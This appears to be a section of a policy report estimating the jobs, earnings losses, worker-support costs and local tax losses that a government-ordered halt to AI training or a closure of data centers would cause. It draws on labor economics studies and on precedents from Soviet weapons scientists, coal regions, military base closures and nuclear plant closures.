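*How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) compares the number of jobs companies promise during and after construction. Meta expects more than 4,000 people to work on its El Paso campus at the peak of construction and more than 300 once it opens. Microsoft expects more than 6,000 workers at the peak of construction on its 2-gigawatt project in Pecos, Texas, and "hundreds" afterward. Amazon promises 2,250 construction jobs and 750 permanent ones in northwest Louisiana.

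No agency counts the people who build data centers, and two rough methods of estimating their number give very different totals. One starts from spending. Epoch AI puts investment in early 2026 at 1.4 percent of US GDP, or about $470 billion a year. *The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom, 2026) attributes 60 percent of a data center's cost to chips and servers, which leaves about $190 billion for buildings and their equipment. A builders' association estimates that each $1 billion of construction spending creates about 3,450 jobs, according to Bisnow's *Data Centers, Immigration Action Add To Construction Labor Shortage*. At that rate, $190 billion supports about 650,000 workers. That is about 8 percent of US construction workers, who numbered 8.34 million in May according to ACHR News (2026), a trade publication.

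The other method estimates the workforce from the number of workers needed at each site. At $12 billion per gigawatt, $190 billion pays for almost 16 gigawatts a year. Suppose each gigawatt takes two years to build and needs 4,000 workers at the peak. At a typical large site modeled by the consultancy Chmura, the average workforce is 40 percent of the peak, so each gigawatt would take 3,200 worker-years. Building almost 16 gigawatts a year would therefore employ only about 50,000 workers.

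The headcounts leave out people who build parts in workshops elsewhere, while the spending ratio comes from ordinary construction, which needs fewer generators and transformers per dollar. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* that specialty contractors outside housing added 80,600 jobs to their payrolls in the year to November, but that figure leaves out workers who moved over from other projects. The true number of workers may be in the low hundreds of thousands.

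Official figures for operators are better, but they cover all data centers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) reports 501,000 data center workers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. Most of them run ordinary computing and would keep their jobs. If the United States has about 26 gigawatts of AI capacity and 400 operators per gigawatt, its AI sites have only about 10,000 operators.

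Data centers' effects on local employment are small too. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compare places where companies built data centers with places where companies announced data centers but later canceled them. A typical county gained about 100 to 200 jobs, and wages did not change.

Many of the chip and equipment makers operate outside the United States, as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga note in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people. The US semiconductor industry had about 345,000 workers in 2023, many of them making chips for cars, phones and other products that a halt would not affect.

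| Group | Rough number | Training halt | General closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center builders, US | 50,000–650,000 | Lose work on sites meant for training | Lose work within weeks |
| Operators of AI sites, US | 10,000 | Mostly stay | Leave over weeks or months |
| Researchers in restricted fields, worldwide | Thousands to tens of thousands | Stop restricted work at once | Stop restricted work at once |
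| Chip and equipment makers | No count for AI alone | Lose work as orders run out | Lose more work, also after a delay |
| Staff of firms built on AI services | No official count | Mostly stay | Lose work when the service stops |

Chip factories would cut jobs later than builders because a wafer takes about three months or more to process and customers may still accept finished orders. Some workers who run the clusters would stay through a closure to guard the site or remove equipment. Workers at businesses that depend on AI are the hardest to count because government surveys record whether a business uses AI, but not how much it depends on it. The surveys would count a law firm that drafts letters with a chatbot alongside a company that resells the same model, though only the law firm could survive without it.

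### What job loss does to earnings

The standard evidence comes from Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), who used state records from 1974 to 1986 to follow Pennsylvania workers with at least six years at one employer. The earnings of those who left during mass layoffs began to fall about three years before they left. More than five years afterward, they were still earning about 25 percent less than expected, based on the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs.

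Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records to follow men who had worked for at least three years at firms with 50 or more employees. They added up the losses over 20 years, discounting later years at 5 percent. A man who lost his job in a mass layoff lost 1.4 years of his former pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. A shutdown that set off a recession could therefore double each worker's loss of earnings.

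Walker (2013) studied how a government rule affected workers' earnings, so the cause is closer to that of an ordered shutdown. After the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, some plants came under stricter limits and others did not. The average worker in the newly regulated plants lost earnings worth about 20 percent of one year's pay. That average includes workers who stayed, but almost all the loss fell on those who left. Most of the plants kept running, so 20 percent is probably too low for a site that closes completely.

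Newer studies look at why the losses last. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) followed workers in Washington State who lost jobs during the Great Recession. About 70 percent moved to employers that generally paid at least as well as the old one, yet their own hourly pay fell. More than half of the wage loss came from losing a job that suited them unusually well. Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, because new jobs in the same occupation require skills that the displaced workers lack.

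Data center operators who have spent years at one employer resemble the workers in these samples fairly well, though many AI sites are too new for their staff to have done so. Builders differ from the samples because they expect each project to end. An electrician loses the next job rather than a long career with one firm, so how well they recover depends on who else is hiring.

Many builders are currently short of workers. In 2025, 92 percent of construction firms that were hiring had trouble finding qualified workers, according to an industry survey reported by Fortune (2026). In September 2026, an average of 47 percent of homebuilders reported shortages in each of nine trades. An electrician who loses a data center job might find new work quickly but earn less. Osmonbekov reports that pay rose 6.7 percent in a year at nonresidential electrical contractors, compared with 2.6 percent at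 residential ones, and that data center developers also pay for overtime, travel, meals and housing.

Homebuilding could not absorb everyone, though. Residential contractors cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November, and Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, mainly blames the slump on high mortgage rates and house prices. Having more electricians available would not lower either. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, finds that four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related infrastructure account for essentially all the net job growth in construction and manufacturing. Other projects could probably take on 50,000 laid-off builders within a year, but if 650,000 lost their jobs, many would be competing for the same few openings.

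### Which kinds of support work

The best US evidence favors wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, offered it as an option for workers aged 50 or over. They could receive half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years. Younger workers had only the standard program, which combined mandatory training with longer unemployment benefits.

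Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used that age limit to measure the effect by comparing people just above and just below 50 among 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. The rules of other programs, notably disability insurance, also change at 50, so they subtracted the difference between the same age groups among workers whose firms had applied and been turned down.

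Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than those just too young to qualify. Over four years, they earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than the younger group's average of $68,630. Most of the extra earnings came from spending about 16 fewer weeks out of work. The program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. It did not lead more people to change industry or move, and the gain in employment disappeared after four years.

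The result calls for caution because it applies to people aged about 50, and because a program covering far more workers might help some of them take jobs that others would have had. A program's rules also affect how many workers benefit. Canada tested a 75 percent subsidy but required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. Germany required workers to apply before starting the new job, and few signed up. Officials should therefore automatically enroll everyone who leaves a closed site. They would also need a higher limit than the US program's $10,000 over two years, because an electrician whose pay fell from $100,000 to $80,000 would be due $20,000 over that period at the same 50 percent rate.

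The evidence on retraining is mixed. Muhlhausen's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a 2012 Mathematica evaluation as proof that the federal program of that name didn't work. In that study, participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar workers who did not take part. But the people who chose the program may have had worse prospects to begin with.

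*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) avoids much of this problem by comparing workers whose applications were assigned almost at random to more or less lenient officials. Workers who got in because of a lenient official earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) uses Virginia records and finds that training and wage insurance may have similar long-run effects. Retraining therefore seems worth offering to younger workers who want it, but requiring it of everyone would keep some electricians out of jobs they could start immediately.

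Short-time work schemes subsidize employers that cut hours instead of jobs. Giupponi and Landais (2023) found that Italy's scheme preserved many jobs during the Great Recession. But when demand stayed low, it also kept workers in weak firms and slowed hiring at stronger ones. Such a scheme would suit a six-month pause in which operators have to keep a site ready to restart, but it would waste money at a site that is closing permanently.

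Severance pay is quick and needs no new agency. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) studied an Austrian rule that gave two months' pay to people who had been in a job for at least three years. People just over the three-year threshold found new work 8 to 12 percent more slowly than those just under it, and their next jobs were no better. Severance therefore protects a family's budget but doesn't improve its later earnings. US law normally requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but allows less when the cause was unforeseeable. A sudden shutdown order could therefore leave workers without notice or pay.

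Early retirement helps people who are unlikely to find similar work, and Germany offers it to coal workers from age 58 as part of its coal exit. It is expensive per person and may harm some recipients. Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2010) found that each extra year of early retirement raised Austrian blue-collar men's risk of dying before 67 by 2.4 percentage points, but found no such effect for women.

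Public hiring has the weakest record. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of employment programs and found that subsidized public jobs had small or negative effects on later employment. Many of those jobs existed only to occupy people. A halt would create some useful work that electricians and technicians already have the skills to do, such as guarding chips, dismantling racks and upgrading the grid.

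Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse for new applicants in July 2022. Even when it was open, it covered job losses caused by trade, not those caused by a government order. A shutdown law would therefore have to create its own program.

### Keeping AI researchers from working elsewhere

AI researchers are unlikely to need help finding a job, because banks and software companies would hire many of them. The reason to pay them is security, since a country with hidden chips would also need people who know how to train large models, and a halt would put thousands of them out of work at once.

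Western governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists had worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or missiles, and many had lost most of their pay. In 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up a science center in Moscow that would pay these scientists for peaceful research. A second center opened in Ukraine. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for Congress, puts the pay for senior scientists at $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian earned about $4. By March 2001, donors had spent $328.5 million on projects at the two centers.

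The best-known evaluation of the Western grant programs is a survey of more than 600 Russian scientists by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber. About 21 percent said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that the share was 12 percent among people who had received Western grants and 25 percent among the rest. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber judged the programs an overall success.

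This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Nobody assigned the grants at random, so scientists with Western contacts may have been more likely to win them and less willing to go to Iran anyway. The survey measured only what people said they would consider. Russia's nuclear ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes. The science center program also paid for the survey.

Small payments can evidently keep scientists working, though not necessarily in their own country. In 1993 the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to Soviet scientists with at least three recent publications in leading journals. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compared scientists just above and below that cutoff and found that the grants more than doubled publications and kept people in science, especially outside Moscow. The grants seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow, and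 a separate grant for the research teams of top scientists seems to have increased it. The published version (Ganguli 2017) found that the original grants had lasting effects.

The auditors found large gaps in the official programs. Only about 6,500 senior scientists, between 9 and 22 percent of the total, worked on US-funded projects in 2000. Three-quarters of them did so for four and a half months or less, and the agreements did not allow auditors to ask what they did with the rest of their time. Four military biology institutes never submitted a proposal.

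A sister program at the US Energy Department had trouble choosing the right people. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), more than half of the about 6,450 scientists the program paid claimed no weapons experience. Some institutes used the money to recruit younger staff, and the department had no plan for ending the program. The department later had its intelligence office check participants' backgrounds and, according to GAO, phased out more than 50 low-priority projects.

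Nobody knows how many scientists would have left without the money. About 300 former staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, but the number who went to hostile states is unknown. One former institute director wrote that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 because he was desperate for work. The National Academies warned that "one or two" spies like Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets, could do serious damage. A program that halves the number of scientists willing to work for hostile states may therefore still leave enough to do such damage.

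The same is true of AI researchers, and they are harder to keep. A Soviet physicist might stay for $500, while a leading AI researcher can earn millions of dollars a year. A halt would also wipe out much of the value of their company shares, so some would lose a fortune. Others might want to continue because they believe the halt is wrong, and no salary would change their minds. But a defector would need thousands of chips to do much with this knowledge. Preventing illegal projects therefore has to depend mainly on controlling the hardware, with payments reducing the number of people such projects could recruit.

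Paying 20,000 researchers $300,000 a year each would cost governments $6 billion a year, or about 0.9 percent of what the largest US technology companies were expected to spend on clusters in 2026. The Soviet experience suggests that the posts should be full-time, so that researchers have little time for other employers, that governments should check that applicants have restricted skills, and that the program should have an end date or a regular review. Governments should also avoid relying on one host country. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, Russia spent more than a year signaling that it would leave the Moscow center, which could not operate there without Russia's consent.

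### What the researchers would do instead

Safety research is the obvious alternative for people who trained large models. They know how these models fail, and a halt is meant to give safety work time to catch up. But the field couldn't employ everyone at once, because it has few experienced supervisors and its experiments need chips and access to models. Some people who are excellent at making training faster may also have little talent for, or interest in, finding out why a model deceives its users.

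Safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers first developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and companies then used it to turn raw language models into popular chatbots. Under the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose, a study of how models reason could count as either permitted or banned, and a researcher who guessed wrong might face prosecution. Officials would need to publish lists of permitted topics and answer questions quickly, or cautious researchers would abandon useful work.

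The effect would vary widely by specialty. A researcher who builds models for medical images or self-driving cars could probably continue under the draft's exceptions. Researchers who design more efficient ways to train general-purpose models would lose the right to work in their field, even at a university. Graduate students may have spent years on theses that they could no longer finish or publish.

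Verification would provide some jobs. If each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database needed 20 technical specialists, inspection would create about 2,000 jobs, enough for a tenth of the researchers in the example. The draft also relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research. Governments could make regular interviews a condition of the salary, which would fill the gap the auditors found in the science centers. They would have to limit the questions to restricted work, since researchers who feared constant surveillance might refuse the money and leave.

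### A package for the 1-gigawatt campus

The cost for the hypothetical campus depends on when the order arrives. If it comes in mid-construction, 4,000 builders lose their jobs. That is Meta's figure for El Paso and somewhat more per gigawatt than Microsoft's. If the campus is already running, it has 500 staff and contractors, of whom 100 stay to guard and dismantle it and 400 leave. The other assumptions are:

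- Everyone earned $100,000 a year.
- Builders receive two months' pay, and permanent staff receive six because they had no reason to expect the job to end.
- Half of each group needs income support at 60 percent of former pay, for four more months in the case of builders and six in the case of permanent staff.
- Half of each group takes a job at 20 percent lower pay and receives wage insurance for two years.
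- Retraining costs $15,000 each for 400 builders and 100 permanent staff.
- Moving costs $10,000 each for 1,000 builders and 100 permanent staff.
- Twenty older members of the permanent staff retire on 60 percent of their pay for three years.
- Administration adds 5 percent.

| Item | Mid-construction | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Severance | $67 million | $20 million |
| Income support | $40 million | $6 million |
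| Wage insurance | $40 million | $4 million |
| Retraining | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Moving costs | $10 million | $1 million |
| Early retirement | None | $3.6 million |
| Administration | $8 million | $1.8 million |
| Total | $171 million | $38 million |
| Per displaced worker | $43,000 | $95,000 |

Even the larger total is less than half of 1 percent of the $38 billion cost of building the campus. But the estimate assumes that other employers are hiring. If every large site stopped at once, three-quarters of the builders might need a full year of income support and then have to take jobs that pay 30 percent less. The cost would rise to about $370 million.

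Neither version of the package would fully replace workers' lost pay. If the 4,000 builders each lost 1.4 years of pay, as Davis and von Wachter found for workers laid off in good economic years, their losses would total $560 million, and the $171 million package would cover less than a third. Their actual losses are probably smaller, since builders change employers often anyway. If the 400 permanent staff each lost 1.4 years of pay, their losses would total $56 million, and their package would cover about two-thirds.

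Researchers would cost more than everyone else. If the campus accounted for 6 percent of the 20,000 researchers, matching its share of computing capacity, that would be 1,200 people at $360 million a year. They work elsewhere, and a government would pay them from a national or international fund. The budget therefore depends much more on how many researchers officials choose to retain than on how generously they support electricians.

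At $43,000 per worker, support for builders across the United States would cost between $2 billion and $28 billion, depending on which count of workers is right. A government could get better figures before setting a budget by requiring contractors to report who works on each large site.

Workers also need to know who will pay them. In a US bankruptcy, unpaid wages rank ahead of most other unsecured claims, but only up to about $17,000 per worker, and the process can take months. A government could pay workers at once and then claim the money from the owner. For new sites, Bernstein and Bloom want developers to sign project labor agreements, which are contracts with unions, signed before construction starts, that set pay and conditions for everyone on the site. Such an agreement could also specify severance if the government cancels the project, secured by a bond like the one for clearing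 the site.

Many construction workers would be far from home when the shutdown order came, because developers bring in crews from other states. Developers pay for these crews' housing, and the workers would lose it along with their jobs. Support should be available to workers wherever they live, because a program limited to residents of the host county would miss many of those who built the campus.

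### Jobs lost and automation avoided

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would help prevent mass unemployment caused by AI, and that people who don't fear superintelligence might support it for this reason. Bernstein and Bloom, however, describe building trades unions threatening to withhold support from candidates who oppose data center projects.

A halt would have to save quite a small number of jobs to offset the jobs it ended. If it ended the work of 650,000 builders, 10,000 operators and 20,000 researchers, the total would be about 0.4 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls, or 0.05 percent with the low estimate for builders. These totals leave out chipmakers, AI service firms and anyone who lost work in a wider recession, so the true threshold is higher.

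It is uncertain whether a halt would save that many jobs, because the evidence on automation so far is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. They ruled out average effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or hours.

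The two findings are compatible, since a drop in hiring of young people may not show up in an average across all ages. Both studies end before the much more capable models of 2026, so neither is a good guide to what the next models would do. They are also weak evidence for a halt to training, because they measure automation by existing models, which would stay in use. Employers have not yet adopted those models everywhere, so some automation would continue for years after a halt. A halt would protect only the jobs that today's models can't do but their successors could.

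A general closure would protect more jobs because it would also remove existing models. But it would take tools away from people who use AI in their work and put the firms that sell those tools out of business.

A halt could help workers even if it only delayed automation. Suppose AI would eventually displace 1 million workers who earn $60,000 a year. At Davis and von Wachter's rates, they would lose a total of about $168 billion if they were displaced when unemployment was high, and $84 billion if they were displaced when jobs were plentiful. A delay that spread the job losses over more years could therefore save workers a lot of money, provided the halt itself did not cause high unemployment.

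## Supporting the places that depend on data centers and chips

A few hundred people can run a large data center campus. They are a small part of a county's workforce, but the campus can pay a large part of the county's taxes. After a closure, most host regions would therefore mainly lose funding for schools, roads and other public services. Where a site is still under construction, the region would first lose the builders and their spending. Countries that make AI chips would first lose exports.

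### How a county comes to depend on a data center

American counties, cities and school districts rely largely on property tax, and in many states they can tax equipment as well as land and buildings. A data center holds an unusual amount of taxable property on a small piece of land and adds no students to local schools. *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), by the economic development director of Loudoun County, Virginia, shows that data centers there are assessed at $858 per square foot, more than three times as much as the next most valuable use.

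The tax on equipment can bring in more than the tax on buildings, but its revenue also falls faster. Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor, values computers at 50 percent of their purchase price in the first year and at only 5 percent once they are five years old, according to its *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). Revenue therefore avoids falling only if owners keep buying new machines. So far they have, and the county's revenue from data centers grew from $22.9 million in 2016 to $465.9 million in 2025. The 2025 amount equals about 24 percent of the general revenue in the county's *FY2027 Budget*.

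A county that expects income from a data center to last may borrow to build roads, water mains and schools. Developers can build a very large data center in 18 to 24 months, according to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, but a county often repays its bonds over 20 years or more. If the data center closes before the bonds are repaid, the county still has to make the remaining payments.

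State budgets are starting to depend on data centers too. Virginia has introduced a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity they use, which could raise up to $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. In Virginia, the hypothetical campus would pay about $78 million of that.

### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington, has had data centers for almost 30 years and claims the highest concentration of them in the world. They provide almost 40 percent of its tax revenue (Marketplace, *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end*, 2026). A local civic group puts their share of local taxes only at 45 percent (Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition, *FY 2027 Budget*, 2026). The county expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year (Sowers, *Virginia pushes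 back on data centers*, 2026), and its whole budget, including schools, is $5.4 billion (Blue Ridge Leader, *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*).

The county has used the money to build schools and roads and to lower taxes on homes. Its property tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of value in fiscal year 2012 to $0.805 in 2026. Rizer says data centers save the average homeowner about $3,800 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative*. The lower rate saves that much on a home worth about $790,000. The figure may overstate the effect of data centers, because rising home values also allow a county to lower its rate. *Data Centers Help Local Communities* (2026), by the industry group NetChoice, claims that the typical homeowner would pay about $5,800 more a year without data centers.

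Loudoun County was worried about its data center revenue before anyone proposed a shutdown. As equipment ages, the county has to approve new data centers to keep that revenue up, and residents increasingly object to them. The county has set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund, but its tax commissioner, Robert Wertz, told Marketplace that the fund is meant for "blips" caused by wrong estimates. A fund holding 10 percent of a year's data center revenue, or $130 million, could replace that revenue for about five weeks.

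The county's long-term plans protect it better. Its six-year construction program costs $4.25 billion, of which it plans to borrow $2.37 billion. It will pay $1.25 billion directly from local taxes, up from $903 million in an earlier program, using surplus data center revenue in place of new debt. The Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition's *County Fiscal Vision* describes this as part of a shift toward steadier finances. If data center revenue stopped, Loudoun could cancel projects it had planned to pay for in cash, but it would still have to repay its bonds.

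Closing AI clusters would cost Loudoun only part of the $1.3 billion, because many of its data centers run ordinary websites and business software. The totals above don't separate AI equipment from the rest. If AI sites paid a quarter of the tax, the direct loss would be $325 million a year. Halting construction would also hurt, since the coalition attributes 69 percent of the growth in local taxes to data centers.

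### Construction towns in Texas

Abilene, home of the Stargate campus, depends more on construction. Oracle's representatives say the project created 9,000 construction jobs and will leave 1,000 long-term ones, according to Texas Standard's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*. The city council gave the project an 85 percent tax abatement, but Oracle still expects Abilene to receive about $30 million a year. Some of that comes from construction workers who shop and stay in the city, so it would shrink when construction ended even if the campus stayed open.

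The same influx of workers has caused a housing shortage. A sudden halt would free homes and lower rents, which would help tenants but hurt anyone who had borrowed to build apartments. Past booms suggest that shops and restaurants would also suffer. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2005) studied the coal boom of the 1970s and the bust that followed in four US states. They found that every ten mining jobs added in the boom created fewer than two jobs in local services, while every ten lost in the bust eliminated 3.5.

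Schools have the most property tax at stake. *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), by the consultancy The Perryman Group, projects that a large campus in Abilene, Texas, would at maturity generate $166.7 million a year for the school district, $21.6 million for the city and $20.2 million for the surrounding county. These amounts include tax from other businesses that the campus would attract. Texas adjusts its aid to school districts as their taxable property changes, so the state would absorb much of the schools' loss, but the city and county would have no such protection.

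Local governments in Texas have often given up a lot of tax for few guaranteed jobs. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, examined 53 agreements covering 34 data centers. The agreements guarantee 465 jobs in total, and about half have no job requirement. The lost tax comes to more than $2 million per guaranteed job, although the sites may employ more people than they promised. Guadalupe County officials approved an estimated $500 million tax abatement for a project they expect to add 480 jobs, according to The Real Deal's *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026).

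Very small counties could be the most exposed. Dickens County, where cattle far outnumber people, hosts a campus with 800 megawatts of approved power, according to The Texas Spur's *$20.5M tax abatement paves way for Galaxy growth in Dickens County*. Galaxy owns the campus and works there with CoreWeave, and investors sold both companies' bonds in October. A county like this could lose its largest taxpayer to bankruptcy long before any government ordered a shutdown.

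### What a county would lose with the campus

Suppose the 1-gigawatt campus is in a county with Prince William's tax rates of $0.865 per $100 of value for buildings and $4.50 per $100 for computers. Prince William values 1,483 megawatts of fully equipped data centers at $15.5 billion. At the same value per megawatt, the campus's buildings and land would be worth about $10.5 billion. Its servers and networks cost $26 billion. The county's report gives only the first and last steps of the depreciation schedule, so the middle three percentages below are assumptions.

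| Year | Share of equipment cost taxed | Tax on equipment | Tax on buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $585 million | $90 million | $675 million |
| 2 | 35% | $410 million | $90 million | $500 million |
| 3 | 20% | $234 million | $90 million | $324 million |
| 4 | 10% | $117 million | $90 million | $207 million |
| 5 | 5% | $59 million | $90 million | $149 million |

Without new chips, the county would lose 78 percent of its first-year revenue by the fifth year even if the campus stayed open.

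If the campus closes after two years in a general shutdown and the owner removes the chips, only the buildings remain taxable. At the $3 billion resale value assumed earlier, they would bring in $26 million a year in taxes. If the county also borrowed $300 million for roads, water and schools at 4 percent over 20 years, its loan payments would be $22 million a year. The next table compares the third year with and without the closure, assuming any tax abatement continues.

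| Abatement | Expected tax | Tax after closure | Loss | Left after debt payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $324 million | $26 million | $298 million | $4 million |
| 50% | $162 million | $13 million | $149 million | −$9 million |
| 85% | $49 million | $4 million | $45 million | −$18 million |

A county that gave a large tax break has less revenue to lose, but the tax it still collects no longer covers its debt. Some agreements let a county reclaim past tax breaks if the company leaves early, though the company could argue that a government order excuses it from repaying.

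If all other property in the county is worth $20 billion, replacing the full $298 million would add $1.49 per $100 to the tax rate. The owner of a $400,000 home would pay almost $6,000 more a year. With the 85 percent abatement, the increase would be about $900. The county could cut spending instead, but much of the cut would fall on schools, which get 57 percent of Prince William's general revenue.

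How long the county has to adjust depends on how much of the earlier revenue it saved. If it saved half of the first two years' revenue without an abatement, it would have $588 million, enough to cover the losses for almost three years. If it spent everything, it might have less than a year. Prince William taxes whatever property a company has there on January 1, so after a shutdown order in early January the company would still owe most of that year's tax, while an order in late December could cancel the next year's. Chips stored on the site under seal would remain taxable, although the owner would probably argue that they had lost most of their value.

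### Countries that export chips

Some countries depend on AI hardware much as Loudoun depends on data centers. The figures below are for 2025, the last full year, and come from Taiwan's finance ministry, South Korea's trade ministry and ASML's accounts.

| Economy | Exports or sales | Share of goods exports |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $474 billion of electronic components, computers and communications equipment | About 74% |
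| South Korea | $173 billion of semiconductors | About 24% |
| Netherlands | €33 billion in sales by ASML | About 4–5% |

These shares are upper limits, because they include chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. TSMC said AI accelerators provided a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025, so most of its business would survive a halt to AI. Taiwan's server makers are more exposed. Taiwan's exports of computers and communications equipment rose by about $119 billion in 2025, largely because of AI servers. If a shutdown reversed only that increase, Taiwan would lose nearly a fifth of its exports. The loss of income would be smaller, since the servers contain many imported parts.

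South Korea's risk is concentrated in memory chips, which are in short supply. If AI companies stopped buying them, other customers could get more memory at lower prices, but Samsung and SK Hynix would earn much less. The Netherlands is less exposed as a country, but the area around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters, is heavily exposed. In 2024 the Dutch government announced a €2.5 billion program, largely for housing, transport and technical education there, after ASML warned that it might expand elsewhere. Like a county that issues bonds to build for a data center, the government is spending on growth that a shutdown could prevent, although a national government can bear the loss more easily.

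A halt that stops only large training runs would hurt these countries less than a general closure would, because customers would still buy chips for inference. Krueger's hardwired pause could give the factories several years of work replacing existing chips.

Any agreement to limit chip production needs the cooperation of these governments, so they are in a strong position to ask for help. Fully compensating for lost exports would be very expensive. Supporting displaced workers and cities such as Hsinchu and Eindhoven would cost much less than replacing the sales of profitable companies.

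### Germany's coal regions

Germany has promised the most money. A 2020 law offers up to €40 billion by 2038 to regions that mine lignite, a soft brown coal. The states choose how to invest €14 billion of this, and the other €26 billion goes to federal projects such as railways, roads and research institutes. A separate program provides up to about €4.8 billion for older coal workers who retire early.

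The industry had only about 20,000 direct workers when parliament passed the law, so the regional funding alone comes to about €2 million per job, far more than replacing those jobs should cost. But the money also secured political support for the coal exit, and the eastern regions had already lost much of their industry after German reunification.

One early result is in Cottbus, where the national railway opened a new train maintenance works in 2024 and planned to create 1,200 jobs, years before the region's last coal plants were due to close. In a 2023 interim evaluation, the economic research institutes IWH and RWI found it too early to measure the program's effect on growth and employment. Critics argue that aging regions need workers more than jobs, and that some of the money pays for public works that would have gone ahead anyway.

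### Military bases and nuclear towns

US military base closures offer a longer record. In four rounds between 1988 and 1995, the government decided to close 97 major bases, and the law gave the military up to six years to finish each closure. A 2005 GAO audit found that new jobs on the former bases equaled about 85 percent of the roughly 130,000 civilian jobs lost. About 70 percent of the affected communities had unemployment at or below the national average. Federal agencies provided about $1.9 billion in direct aid, or roughly $15,000 per lost civilian job.

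Hooker and Knetter (2001) compared counties that lost military bases with other counties. Employment fell by no more than the number of jobs that left the base, and income per person hardly changed. One reason is that military families moved away and no longer needed local services. Construction crews would also leave a data center site, but permanent residents of Loudoun would still need their schools.

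Outcomes vary widely around the averages. Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire, about an hour from Boston, closed in 1991 and became a business park with an airport. The site now has more than 10,000 jobs. Loring Air Force Base, in a remote part of Maine, closed in 1994, and the population of the neighboring town of Limestone fell from 9,922 in 1990 to 2,361 in 2000. Both bases had long runways and empty buildings, so location probably explains much of the difference.

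Towns that lost nuclear plants are a closer comparison for data center towns because they lost a single large taxpayer. Maine Yankee paid more than 90 percent of Wiscasset's property taxes before it closed in the 1990s. When a plant in Zion, Illinois, closed in 1998, the city lost about half of its tax base, and tax rates for everyone else rose steeply. Spent fuel remains at both sites, which makes their land harder to reuse.

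Towns got more help in later closures. Vermont Yankee's owner announced in August 2013 that the plant would close at the end of 2014 and agreed to pay $10 million over five years for economic development in the county. Towns around Indian Point, north of New York City, had four years' notice before the plant closed in 2021. A New York State fund can replace up to 80 percent of a community's lost tax revenue in the first year and a smaller share in each later year. In 2018, California approved $85 million for communities around the Diablo Canyon plant, seven years before its planned closure. The state later decided to keep the plant open.

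Places tended to recover when they were near a large city, had a site that new employers could use quickly, and had enough time to plan. These cases don't prove that aid caused the recovery, since places near growing cities might have recovered anyway. On this evidence, Loudoun has better prospects than Dickens County, even though Loudoun has much more revenue to lose.

### Choices for a planner

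Advance notice of a closure costs governments little when they can give it. A county with three years' warning can stop borrowing, leave vacancies unfilled and raise taxes gradually. But it may have to set money aside itself, because its tax revenue will start to fall once owners expect the closure and stop buying equipment. If an emergency leaves no time for notice, counties will need money instead.

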